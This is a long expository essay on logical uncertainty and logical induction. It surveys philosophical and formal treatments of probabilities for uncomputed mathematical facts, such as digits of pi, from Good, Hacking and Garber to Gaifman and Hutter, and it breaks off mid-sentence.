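# Logical Induction: A Foundational Question Answered Rather Than Dissolved

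## Uncertainty about mathematics, and two ways to treat a confusing question

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that logic or computation settles but that the uncertain person has not worked out. For example, mathematics determines the 87,653rd digit of pi, but someone who has never computed it will usually give a 10% chance that it is a 7, and most people would find that sensible. Standard probability theory does not allow this answer, because its rules require a probability of 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it is not. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950, and philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have worked on it since. In 2016, five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, proposed a precise standard for such probabilities, called logical induction, and an algorithm that meets it.

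*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows which program the computer runs but still cannot predict its output. The input may have come from a coin toss that the observer did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and someone has to look at the coin to reduce it. Alternatively, the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and the observer has not done the calculation. The observer can resolve this uncertainty by thinking, without any further observation of the world. Most real cases involve both kinds, since people are usually unsure of both the facts and what follows from them.

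### Why the laws of probability leave no room for doubt

One law of probability holds that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. This is hard to dispute in ordinary cases. Heavy rain implies rain, for example, so rain is at least as probable as heavy rain. But the same law leads to certainty about a digit of pi in a three-line argument. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true.

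1. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because a provable claim follows from any claim whatever.
2. So Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ).
3. But Pr(1 + 1 = 2) = 1, and therefore Pr(φ) = 1.

If the digit is not a 7, the same steps applied to the denial of φ give Pr(φ) = 0. The law applies to every implication that holds, even one that nobody has noticed, such as the implication in the first line. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be certain of every logical truth and of every logical consequence of what she believes. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience.

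A sentence is provable in a formal theory, or is a theorem of it, if some proof ends with that sentence. A formal theory is a set of sentences, called axioms, in a language with a fixed grammar. Peano arithmetic, the standard example, has axioms for the whole numbers: each number has a successor, addition and multiplication work in the familiar way, and any property that holds of zero and passes from each number to the next holds of all numbers. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Garrabrant and colleagues use a single rule, modus ponens, which takes "A" and "if A then B" and yields "B". A program can check such a list. A program can also print all the theorems of the theory by running through every possible proof in order of length, though it may take extremely long to reach an interesting one. Peano arithmetic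 can express claims about the digits of pi, and a calculation of a digit can be turned into a proof, so either φ or its denial is a theorem.

A function is computable if some program produces the right output for every input and always finishes, however long it takes. The usual stricter standard is polynomial time, which requires that the number of steps grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. If the steps grow as the cube, doubling the input multiplies the work by eight. If they grow as 2 to the power of the input size, adding a single symbol doubles the work, and the program soon becomes too slow to be useful. An ordinary laptop finds the 87,653rd digit of pi in well under a second. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016) considers digit number 10^100, which as far as he knows nobody has the resources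 to compute. Both digits are computable, and a logically omniscient reasoner would know both.

A set of probabilities is coherent when it agrees with the laws of probability and with the logical relations between claims. Yuan states this in three conditions. A trivially true sentence gets probability 1, equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and the probability of A equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B". If A is the trivial truth, the third condition reduces to the fact that the probabilities of B and not-B add up to 1. The second condition requires omniscience, because every theorem is equivalent to the trivial truth given the axioms, and so gets probability 1 however long its shortest proof. A coherent reasoner must therefore be certain of every digit of pi, since the axioms settle each one. It can still be unsure of sentences that the axioms neither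 prove nor refute. Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so a coherent reasoner may start out doubting that sentence and accept it later.

### Betting against someone who has computed the digit

The classic argument for coherent probabilities, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, concerns bets. It treats a person's probability for a claim as the price at which she will either buy or sell a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If she gives 60% to heads and 60% to tails on the same toss, a bookie can sell her both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so she loses 20 cents whichever way the coin lands. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable at the agent's own odds, that together lose money whatever happens. De Finetti argued that only coherent probabilities are safe from one.

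Now suppose she gives a 10% probability to the digit being a 7 and 90% to it being something else, so that the two add up to 100%. A bookie can still guarantee a profit just by using a computer to calculate the digit before he bets with her. If it is a 7, he buys 100 tickets on "7" from her at 10 cents each. He pays $10 and she owes him $100, so she loses $90. If it is not a 7, he sells her 100 tickets at the same price, and she loses $10 because they are worthless.

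A single ticket on the digit is already a Dutch book against her, because the digit could not have come out differently without contradiction, and she loses in the only possible case. A bookie who peeks at a coin also wins money, but he has not made a Dutch book, because the coin could have landed the other way and the same bet would then have cost him. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that, on de Finetti's terms, a bookie needs only one logical fact that the other party lacks. Her only safe prices are 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others, and to know which is which she would have to do the calculation herself. This is useless as advice to someone with limited time, because she can follow it only by not being uncertain.

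### Credences that people actually hold

Mathematicians assign these forbidden probabilities all the time. If no one has tried to divide a large number N, a reasonable first guess, according to Yuan, is that it has roughly a 1 in ln N chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number near 10^100, that is about 1 in 230, even though whether the number is prime is not random. The 10% for a digit of pi has even less support, since it does not rest on a theorem about how often each digit occurs. When Yuan wrote, it was a wide open problem whether pi is normal in base ten, meaning that all digit strings of the same length occur equally often in the long run.

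Such beliefs can also change through thought alone. In a comment under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about the shape of three-dimensional spaces that Grigori Perelman later proved. By Morgan's account, experts had no common view of the conjecture until William Thurston made it part of a broader one. Evidence for the broader conjecture then persuaded them that the narrower one was true, although Thurston's work had no direct bearing on it. Corfield also gives an example in which someone has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring when the height is set to zero, which a logically omniscient reasoner would already know. A correct formula is certain to pass this test.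 If the chance that the formula is wrong and passes anyway is 10%, Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for updating a probability on evidence, gives a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, that the formula is correct.

People can be right or wrong in these beliefs before anyone has a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues opened their paper with the Riemann hypothesis as a conjecture for which there is "quite a bit of evidence". The hypothesis bears on how far the distribution of the primes can stray from its expected pattern. Most mathematicians thought it was true, and Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, recalls hundreds of published results that begin by assuming it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with the AI system Claude, released a proof consisting of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.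 The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after several independent checkers had accepted it. A mathematician who had been 95% sure on 19 November held a reasonable belief, and the hypothesis turned out to be true, but coherence would have required her to be 100% sure all along, without any reason she could have given.

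The common expectation about matrix multiplication now looks mistaken. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n^3 operations, and the exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. Many researchers expected it to be 2, which would mean that multiplying two tables takes almost as few operations as writing them down. In October 2026, Amir Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) set out a method that reaches 9/4. The exponent could still have been 2, since a better method might have followed. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page preprint with a claimed proof, partly checked by computer, that no method can go below 9/4. Andreas Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof, if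 it holds, makes the expectation of 2 false on a question that has been central to its field for more than fifty years.

One hit and one likely miss are too few to show whether mathematicians' credences are calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match the share of claims that come true. If a calibrated person gives 80% to each of many conjectures, about a fifth of them should fail. Testing calibration takes many credences, written down in advance, and many outcomes. Outcomes have become plentiful, but recorded credences are scarcer. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts dozens of open problems solved within a few months, by AI systems or by people relying heavily on them.

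The other conjectures that Garrabrant and colleagues used as examples have lasted longer. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs differ by no more than 70 million. *Logical Induction* admits that this makes it tempting to raise one's credence in the full conjecture, and asks by how much. The bound stood at 246 from 2014 until the late summer of 2026. In September the statistician Su Weijie announced 186, obtained with an OpenAI model, and said in an interview, 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the conjecture was still far from solved. He explained that even with a strong unproved assumption, present methods get only as far as 6, and that a structural obstacle stands between them and 2. The fall from 246 to 186 is therefore weaker evidence for the conjecture than the numbers suggest,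 and judging how weak requires knowledge of the methods.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, also appears to be open. Miltiadis Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, still treated it as unproved on 4 December 2026, although a preprint on another subject is weak evidence of this. Karazoupis wrote a deliberately faulty version of the conjecture in Lean, using a cut-off subtraction instead of an exact equation, so that 3 + 3 counted as a solution for 20. Lean's checkers correctly accepted the proof, since the faulty sentence follows from the axioms. A machine check establishes that a formal sentence has a proof, but somebody must still establish that the sentence means what people take it to mean. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities did this separately by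 comparing Alpöge's theorem with a statement that experts had already vetted.

### Dissolving a question and answering it

One can try to answer a confusing question like the one about the digit, or try to show that there was nothing to answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Garrabrant and his co-authors worked, discussed the second approach in two essays on the site Read the Sequences. *Dissolving the Question* considers whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if no one hears it. One side uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air, and the other uses it to mean an experience in someone's head. Once the question is split into "Are there vibrations?" and "Does anyone have the experience?", both answers are obvious. In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, Yudkowsky calls this part of the analysis the standard rationalist view.

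Yudkowsky does not think this distinction is enough. People who accept it may still feel that there is a further fact about whether the tree *really* made a sound, and proving that they are confused does not remove the feeling. He wants to explain how a mind produces it. He sketches a simple neural network in which outer units stand for a thing's observable features and a central unit stands for the category "sound". The central unit is a useful shortcut for guessing some features from others. Once every outer unit has its value, there is nothing left to guess, but the central unit can still be on or off, and from the inside that feels like an open question. On this view, dissolving a question means removing the confusion behind it so completely that nothing remains to be answered, and any lingering dissatisfaction is a sign of unfinished work. This standard is severe and partly psychological,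 since readers may differ in whether they still feel dissatisfied.

The companion essay on Read the Sequences, *Wrong Questions*, gives a test for recognising questions that need dissolving, which is to try to imagine a concrete state of the world that would settle the matter. No such state would settle the meaning of "sound". What Elizabeth I thought when she woke on her fortieth birthday is probably lost for good, but the question is a proper one because anyone can imagine possible answers. Answering a question, as opposed to dissolving it, here means accepting it as meaningful and giving it a result that can be checked. The entry on the subject at LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, notes that a question may have a good answer as stated and also need dissolving, and gives free will as an arguable case.

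The question "Is the 87,653rd digit of pi a 7?" easily passes Yudkowsky's test, because there are ten possibilities and a short computation picks one. The question "What probability should someone who has not done the computation give it?" is harder to classify. The digit doesn't come from a random process that would make 10% the correct answer, and the computation gives a digit rather than a probability.

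One might begin to dissolve this second question, as with the tree, by separating two senses of "probability". If the word means a chance out in the world, the digit's chance of being a 7 is 0 or 1. If it means a state of somebody's knowledge, 10% describes a person, and the fixed digit does not contradict it. This removes the apparent paradox, but a full dissolution would also have to explain how a mind that cannot finish a calculation arrives at a degree of confidence, and leave nobody feeling a need to ask which degree is right. The last requirement is hard to meet. Someone who gives 10% to each possible digit and someone who gives 90% to a 7 for no reason are both in a state of knowledge, yet most people want to say that the second is making a mistake. If the two bet against each other on many digits, the second will also, as far as anyone can tell, lose a good deal of money.

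An answer would have to say what the mistake is. That requires a standard that separates good probabilities from bad ones for claims not yet proved or refuted. A reasoner with finite time must be able to meet it, which rules out coherence as it stands. The 10% figure for far-off digits of pi should follow from the standard rather than be written into it. Someone would have to show, preferably with an explicit algorithm, that the standard can be met. And since the everyday notion of a reasonable guess is vague, there would have to be grounds for accepting the exact standard as a fair replacement for it, which philosophers call an explication. For most of the problem's history, nobody had agreed on what such a standard should look like, and Garrabrant and colleagues still named this as a major obstacle in 2016. They introduced their own proposal, which limits the bookie's computing power, with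 a list of seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted a good reasoner to have. Some of these properties cannot be combined in any computable method.

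## From 1950: Philosophers relax the rules of probability or explain the problem away

Philosophers have responded in two ways to the conflict between the laws of probability and a 10% credence that a particular digit of pi is a 7. Some relaxed the laws so that a person could obey them and still doubt a theorem. Others kept the laws and argued that the conflict was a misunderstanding, either because the laws describe an ideal thinker or because doubt about a theorem is really doubt about something else. To test these proposals, suppose a ticket pays $100 if the nth digit of pi is a 7, where n is so large that nobody has computed the digit, and someone has to name a price today at which she would either buy or sell the ticket. Most people would say about $10. A good theory of logical uncertainty would allow that price and explain what is wrong with $90.

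### Probabilities that change through thought alone

One of the earliest relaxations goes back to I. J. Good's 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. Under the standard rule, equivalent sentences must have the same probability. In the version Good later developed, they need the same probability only once the person has seen that they are equivalent, so her probabilities can change because she has thought for longer, even if she has observed nothing new. Good called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic", and applied them to chess. The rules of chess settle whether White can force a win from a given position, but a player who cannot search to the end of the game may still put the chance of this at 70%, and lower it to 40% after finding a good reply for Black.

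In 1967 the statistician L. J. Savage, who had done much to establish the theory of personal probability, raised the digits of pi as a difficulty for his own theory. Someone who has to risk money on a remote digit must compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but could not show it. One source of trouble is a regress, because deciding whether a calculation is worth its cost requires estimating what one would gain from it, which also takes thought.

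### Coherence with what a person has worked out

Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* followed Savage's article in the same issue of the journal *Philosophy of Science*. Hacking replaced logical possibility with what he called personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false. In 1990 Ellery Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, restated the resulting rules along these lines:

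1. No probability is below 0.
2. A sentence must have probability 1 if the person knows that it is true.
3. The probability of "A or B" must equal the sum of the probabilities of A and B if the person knows that A and B are not both true.

Hacking uses "know" in a narrow sense. A person may know A, know "if A then B", and know that modus ponens is valid, yet not know B because he has never put them together. Without this restriction, anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem through repeated use of modus ponens. Hacking also changed the Dutch book argument to allow only a bookie who knows no more than the person he bets against, which excludes one who has computed the digit of pi.

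Richard Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, turned Hacking's idea into a full theory. Each possibility, or "world", makes every sentence the person has an opinion about either true or false, and it need not be logically consistent. Her experience and reasoning rule out some worlds. Her credence c(X) in any sentence X must then be a weighted average over the worlds that remain:

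c(X) = Σ λ_w · v_w(X)

Here v_w(X) is 1 if X is true in world w and 0 if it is false, and the weights λ_w are non-negative and add up to 1. De Finetti proved that a person avoids bets that lose money in every remaining world exactly when her credences have this form. A later theorem gives the same result for accuracy. If her credences do not have this form, some other set of credences is closer to the truth in every remaining world.

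Suppose a person considers three sentences, A, B and C, and has not noticed that C is "A or B". There are eight ways to make the three true or false, and she may hold any three credences, even a lower one in C than in A. Once she notices what C is, only four of the eight ways remain. Her credence in C must then be at least as high as her credence in A and her credence in B, and no higher than their sum.

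Suppose she gives these four worlds weights of 2/12 for A and B both true, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. Her credences are then 25% in A, 67% in B and 75% in C. If she works out that A and B are not both true, she deletes the first world and scales up the other weights so that they add up to 1. Her credences become 10% in A, 60% in B and 70% in C. Pettigrew calls this superconditioning. It works even when she has no sentence to express what she has learned. This matters because people often grasp a logical connection before they have any opinion about a sentence describing it.

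### Evidence older than the theory it supports

Until about 1980, many philosophers of science regarded logical omniscience as a harmless simplification. Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980) made this harder to believe. Bayesians, who model learning as the updating of probabilities, hold that evidence E supports a theory T when the probability of T given E is higher than the probability of T. By Bayes' theorem:

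P(T | E) = P(T) · P(E | T) / P(E)

If scientists already know evidence E, then P(E) and P(E | T) are both 1 for a theory T, so P(T | E) equals P(T). Evidence they already had could therefore never support a new theory. But in 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation partly from an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

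In 1983 Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, blamed the assumption of logical omniscience. In 1915 Einstein learned that his equations entailed Mercury's already known anomaly, and this discovery raised his confidence in them. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen the entailment as soon as he wrote the equations down. Garber also found it absurd to call someone irrational for not knowing the smallest prime above one million, but merely uninformed for not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

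Dynamic probability does not solve Glymour's problem. According to Garber, a person who follows it and learns that hypothesis h entails evidence e must raise P(e | h) to 1 and then restore coherence as best she can. If e is old evidence, P(e | h) is already 1, so she changes nothing. Even when e is new, she has several ways to restore coherence, and her confidence in h may go up, go down or stay the same.

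Garber's own solution was to apply probability theory to one problem at a time, like a pocket calculator. The user enters only the sentences that matter to the problem, and the calculator treats each of them as a single unit without internal structure. One of these units can be "h entails e". Coherence then requires certainty only about tautologies, meaning combinations that are true whichever of the units are true, such as "h or not h". It leaves the probability of "h entails e" open. To give the word "entails" some of its usual meaning, Garber added one condition:

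P(A & B & "A entails B") = P(A & "A entails B")

This means that there is no chance of A being true and entailing B while B is false. Garber proved that a coherent reasoner can satisfy this condition and still be unsure of practically every entailment. She learns an entailment by conditionalising on it, just as she would on an observation. In Garber's numerical example she is already certain of e and spreads her probability as follows:

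| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her probability for h is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When she discovers that h entails e, only the left-hand column remains, and her probability for h rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

Garber had put the proposal to Glymour while Glymour's book was still in manuscript, and Glymour replied in the book. He agreed that the discovery of a logical connection is what matters, but thought that this made degrees of belief a side issue and that the interesting task was to say which connections make evidence relevant to a theory. Garber admitted that he had not checked his account against the history. That would require showing that Einstein was at first unsure of the entailment and that discovering it raised his confidence. Garber expected the details to work out, but called this only an intuition.

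### How much logic a rational person has to see

Eells thought that Garber required both too much and too little. Garber's reasoner must be certain of every tautology built from her units, however long, and a truth table for a sentence with 100 units has more than 10^30 rows. Yet she may doubt "everything that is F is F", because that sentence counts as a single unit. Eells added that two sentences can have the same logical form even though one is built from several units and the other is treated as a single unit. The reasoner must then be certain of the first but may doubt the second, which seems arbitrary.

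Garber had also proved only that discovering an entailment *can* raise confidence in a theory. Richard Jeffrey tried to show when it must. One of his conditions was that confidence in a theory does not fall when we learn only that it implies something about the phenomenon, whether right or wrong. Eells showed that this condition fails in some ordinary cases. Suppose a physicist is 60% confident in a theory and thinks it equally likely to imply the known observation or its opposite. The theory is false if it implies the opposite, so if she learns only that it implies one or the other, her confidence can be at most 50%. She may still be greatly impressed if she then finds that it implies the known observation.

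Eells thought Hacking, on the other hand, required too little. If the bookie can know no more than his customer, a person counts as rational as long as she is not aware of her own incoherence. Someone who never reasons can easily meet this standard. Eells suggested that the complexity of a logical fact should determine whether a rational person has to see it, though he offered no measure of complexity. Alternatively, he suggested that rationality should come in degrees.

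Pettigrew tried to answer the complaint about laziness without such a measure, using a theorem that Good published in 1967. Good proved that someone facing a decision can expect, by her current beliefs, to do at least as well if she first gets free information as if she does not. Logical information takes time and effort to get, so Pettigrew weighs the expected gain against them and faults a person for not reasoning when the gain would have been larger. This explains why a logic teacher has no excuse for doubting a law she has derived a hundred times, while a first-year student who still has to draw up the truth table may have a good one.

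The theorem also gives a partial answer to Savage. Suppose someone offers the $100 ticket on the digit for $8, and the buyer's credence in a 7 is 10%. If she buys at once, her expected profit is $2. If she computes the digit first, she has a 10% chance of making $92 and otherwise does not buy, so her expected profit is $9.20. The computation is worth up to $7.20 to her. A buyer with a credence of 50% expects $42 from buying at once and $46 from computing first, so the computation is worth only $4 to him. If it costs $5, the first buyer should compute the digit and the second should bet immediately. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it does not determine whether 10% or 50% was the right starting credence.

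### Omniscience as an ideal

The most common defence of the standard rules is that they describe an ideal. Physicists calculate with frictionless surfaces, and the friction on real surfaces doesn't refute mechanics. On this view, someone who assigns a 10% probability to a digit of pi having a particular value falls blamelessly short of perfect rationality, and there is no paradox to explain.

*Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Sinan Dogramaci, 2018) sets out an argument for this defence. It seems irrational to accept some premises and reject what follows from them by one very simple step. Logicians have systems of deduction that use only such steps and reach every consequence in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". A person who never failed to take a simple step would therefore accept every logical consequence of her beliefs. Anyone who rejects the conclusion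 has to say where in the chain a perfectly rational person may stop. Lack of time is an obvious excuse, but only for people whose time is limited. Pettigrew agrees that people without such limits have no excuse, because if reasoning takes no time or effort, then by Good's theorem they must do all of it.

Everyday judgments seem to count against the defence, since few people would call a student irrational for being unsure of a complicated formula. Declan Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, argues that such judgments are consistent with a requirement of omniscience and even support it. On Smithies's account, everyone has a justification, independent of experience, for believing the truths of logic, whether or not they have found it.

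Garber's case of Mercury is a serious problem for the analogy with friction. A physicist who ignores friction usually still gets an approximately correct prediction, but if a philosopher assumes Einstein already knew what his equations entailed, Einstein has no reason to become more confident.

The ideal is also a poor guide to setting a price, because a person who imitates the ideal thinker's certainty without computing the digit becomes less accurate. One common measure of error adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 or 0). Someone who gives 10% to each of the ten digits scores 0.81 for the correct digit and 0.01 for each of the other nine, a total of 0.9. Someone who is certain of one digit scores 0 if he is right and 2 if he is wrong. If he is right one time in ten, his average is 1.8, twice the error.

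### Doubt about words, and divided minds

Robert Stalnaker's account goes further towards dissolving the question, because on that account nobody really doubts a mathematical truth. In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so they are all the same proposition, and anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 already believes it. Someone who is unsure about the digit must instead be unsure whether the sentence "the nth digit of pi is a 7" expresses the necessary proposition or the impossible one. That depends on what the words mean, which could have been different, so her doubt concerns a contingent fact, and the laws of probability allow her to give it a probability of 10%. The account also explains why manipulating symbols on paper helps, since it is a way to learn about the symbols.

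In some cases this is clearly the right explanation. Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but not how the Fahrenheit scale works. He may say he does not know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The two temperatures are the same, so he does know the fact, but he does not know that the Fahrenheit phrase describes it. Similarly, a person who has never learned the word "dodecahedron" may say she does not know whether a dodecahedron has 12 faces. Schwarz claims only that some apparent failures of omniscience are like this.

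The digit of pi is harder, because the doubter may know what "pi", "digit" and "7" mean. She may even have written a program that would print the digit if she could wait long enough. What she knows about the words already determines whether the sentence is true, but she hasn't worked out the answer. She has again failed to see a consequence of what she knows, so the original problem also arises for her knowledge of language.

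Stalnaker's remedy is to divide the mind into fragments. Each fragment is a coherent set of beliefs, but a person does not automatically combine them. She may know what a word means in one fragment and how to put words together in another, yet never draw the conclusion that requires both. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed the idea further. On their view, as *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains, a person can access different information under different conditions. For example, many English speakers cannot think of a word that ends in "mt" when asked for one, but agree at once that "dreamt" does when someone shows it to them.

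Fragments explain this sort of lapse well, and they would also explain how someone could forget a digit of pi she once memorised. But nobody has ever stored the nth digit. It follows only from the rules for computing it, and a coherent fragment containing all of these rules would have to give the digit a probability of 0 or 1. To allow a probability of 10%, the account must divide even the rules of arithmetic among fragments that do not share their contents. Jens Christian Bjerring and Weng Hong Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that Stalnaker's combination of doubt about words and divided minds fails. The article on fragmentation and representation processing distinguishes fragments from a rival explanation of why people cannot use all their information.

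### Pricing the ticket today

None of these approaches makes $10 the right price for the ticket:

| Approach | Allows 10%? | Allows 90%? | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic probability | Yes | Yes | Any price, until she sees how the digit follows from something she knows |
| Coherence with what she has worked out | Yes | Yes | Any price, but tickets on the ten digits must total $100 if she knows that exactly one will win |
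| Entailments as single units | Yes | Yes | Any price, with the same total if she enters that fact into the calculator |
| Omniscience as an ideal | No | No | $100 or $0, though she cannot tell which |
| Doubt about words, with or without fragments | Yes | Yes | Any price that fits her other beliefs about the words |

The table omits Savage and Eells because neither gave a rule. Stalnaker's account reinterprets the 10% as the probability that the sentence expresses a truth, but a person who has to price the ticket still needs the same number. Garrabrant and colleagues made a similar complaint about proposals that suspend the laws of probability until a proof arrives, because these proposals leave open what the probability should be before then.

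Hacking's supporters could reply that standard probability theory does not fix the probability of heads in a coin toss either. Someone can coherently give 90% to heads on a coin she has never seen. But many philosophers add the rule that a person who knows the physical chance of an event should give it the same probability, so someone who knows a coin is fair should give heads 50%. This rule does not help with pi, because the digit has no physical chance of 10% to match.

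Another natural addition is a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability if nothing favours one over another. It gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%. But it gives 7 a probability of 50% if someone divides the possibilities into "7" and "not 7", so she needs a reason to prefer one division to the other. Even the sensible division can mislead her. About 5.8% of the powers of 2 begin with a 7 and about 30% begin with a 1, but the principle gives each possible first digit of a large power of 2, from 1 to 9, a probability of about 11%. Anyone who has worked out a few hundred powers of 2 should notice that some first digits are more common than others.

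Recent work on computability does not supply the missing rule either. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Antoine Mercier, Josiah Lopez-Wild and Elijah Spiegel (2026) count the work of Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026) among the contributions to "computable Bayesianism", the search for probabilities that a reasoner could actually use. This is a reasonable requirement for a theory for limited thinkers, but it does not determine which probabilities to assign, because a program can print 90% for every digit as easily as 10%.

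It seems better to learn from digits already computed. Garrabrant and colleagues trace to Savage the idea that, without better information, a claim's probability should roughly match how often similar claims are true. There are 95 sevens among the first 1,000 decimals of pi. A rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one imaginary occurrence of each digit to the count, which gives a probability of 96 / 1,010, or about 9.5%, that the next digit is 7. A reasoner of Garber's kind can reach this number by ordinary conditionalisation if she starts with suitable probabilities, but Garber's rules don't require her to start with them.

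Laplace's rule also ignores the order of the digits, which is not always reasonable. In the decimal expansion 1/7 = 0.142857142857..., one digit in six is a 7. After a few hundred digits, the rule gives a probability of about 17% that each later digit is a 7, although it is easy to see that 7 appears in every sixth place and nowhere else. A standard that requires 10% for pi should require near certainty here, but without assuming that the reasoner can find every pattern, since a program that computes the digits of pi is also a pattern.

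## 1964 to 2016: Formal proposals and proofs that some requirements conflict

While philosophers debated how much logic a rational person must recognize, logicians studied which assignments of probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language obey the laws of probability. Their answers describe what a reasoner could believe after thinking forever, so they do not provide a probability for the value of an uncomputed digit of pi. But they make it possible to prove which properties a computable method of assigning probabilities can have together.

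### Weights on complete theories

A theory is complete if it contains, for every sentence of its language, either that sentence or its denial. Peano arithmetic, if consistent, is not complete, because it does not settle its own consistency. One can complete it by picking a side on each open sentence without ever creating a contradiction, and there are infinitely many ways to do so. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman showed that every coherent assignment of probabilities amounts to spreading one unit of weight over these complete theories:

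P(φ) = μ(the set of complete consistent theories that contain φ)

Here μ is a measure, a function that gives each set of theories its share of the weight. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a coherent reasoner as holding a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to make sentences true or false. If 70% of the weight lies on theories that contain "Peano arithmetic is consistent", that sentence has a probability of 70%. Theorems have a probability of 100%, because every complete theory in the mixture contains them. Pettigrew's average over worlds is similar, but it includes inconsistent worlds until the person has ruled them out.

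Gaifman also stated a condition on universal claims, which says that belief in "for every x" should equal the limit of belief in longer and longer lists of instances:

P(for every x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) and φ(1) and ... and φ(n)) as n grows

Coherence alone guarantees only that a universal claim is no more probable than any finite list of its instances, and it can be less probable. For example, let φ(x) be "x does not encode a proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic", where proofs are written as numbers using Kurt Gödel's method. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each instance is a theorem, since a program can decode the number and check it. A coherent reasoner therefore gives every finite list of instances a probability of 100%. But the universal claim is the consistency sentence, to which the reasoner above gives only 70%. The other 30% lies on theories that contain "some number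 encodes a proof of a contradiction" but also deny this of 0, 1, 2 and every other numeral. These theories are consistent because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the denials. Gaifman's condition requires that they get no weight.

### Learning a general law from its instances

In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir applied this condition to a language that combines arithmetic with empirical statements such as "the nth ball drawn is white". In their framework every truth of arithmetic has probability 1, and only statements about the balls are uncertain. Mercier and colleagues explain that arithmetic stays in the background, where it helps express complicated hypotheses about the balls. This is reasonable for studying science, but it leaves out logical uncertainty because the reasoner is already certain of every digit of pi.

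Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, extended the approach to a richer logic that can also speak about functions and properties. They began with a wish list. Among other things, the probabilities should reduce to ordinary deduction when they are all 0 or 1, and enough instances should be able to confirm a general law. A law implies its instances, so the usual rule for conditional probability gives:

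P(law | first n instances) = P(law) / P(first n instances)

Suppose the law starts at 20%, and the probability that the first n instances all hold falls from 80% to 40% to 25%, approaching 20%. Confidence in the law, given those instances, then rises from 25% to 50% to 80%, approaching 100%. If the probability of the instances levelled off at 40%, confidence in the law could never pass 50%. Gaifman's condition rules this out. But a law that starts at 0% stays there, so Hutter and colleagues added a condition named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Cournot. It gives a positive probability to every sentence that is true in at least one structure where every false generalisation has a counterexample with a name in the language. They proved that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for confirming every universal hypothesis that is true in some such structure,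 and that probabilities meeting both exist.

They also found that Gaifman's condition conflicts with the stronger demand that every sentence true in at least one structure have a positive probability. For example, "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is true in some odd structures, but the condition gives it a probability of 0. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that no program can even approximate the construction's probabilities.

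Abram Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, made the opposite trade in 2012. The method builds a theory at random:

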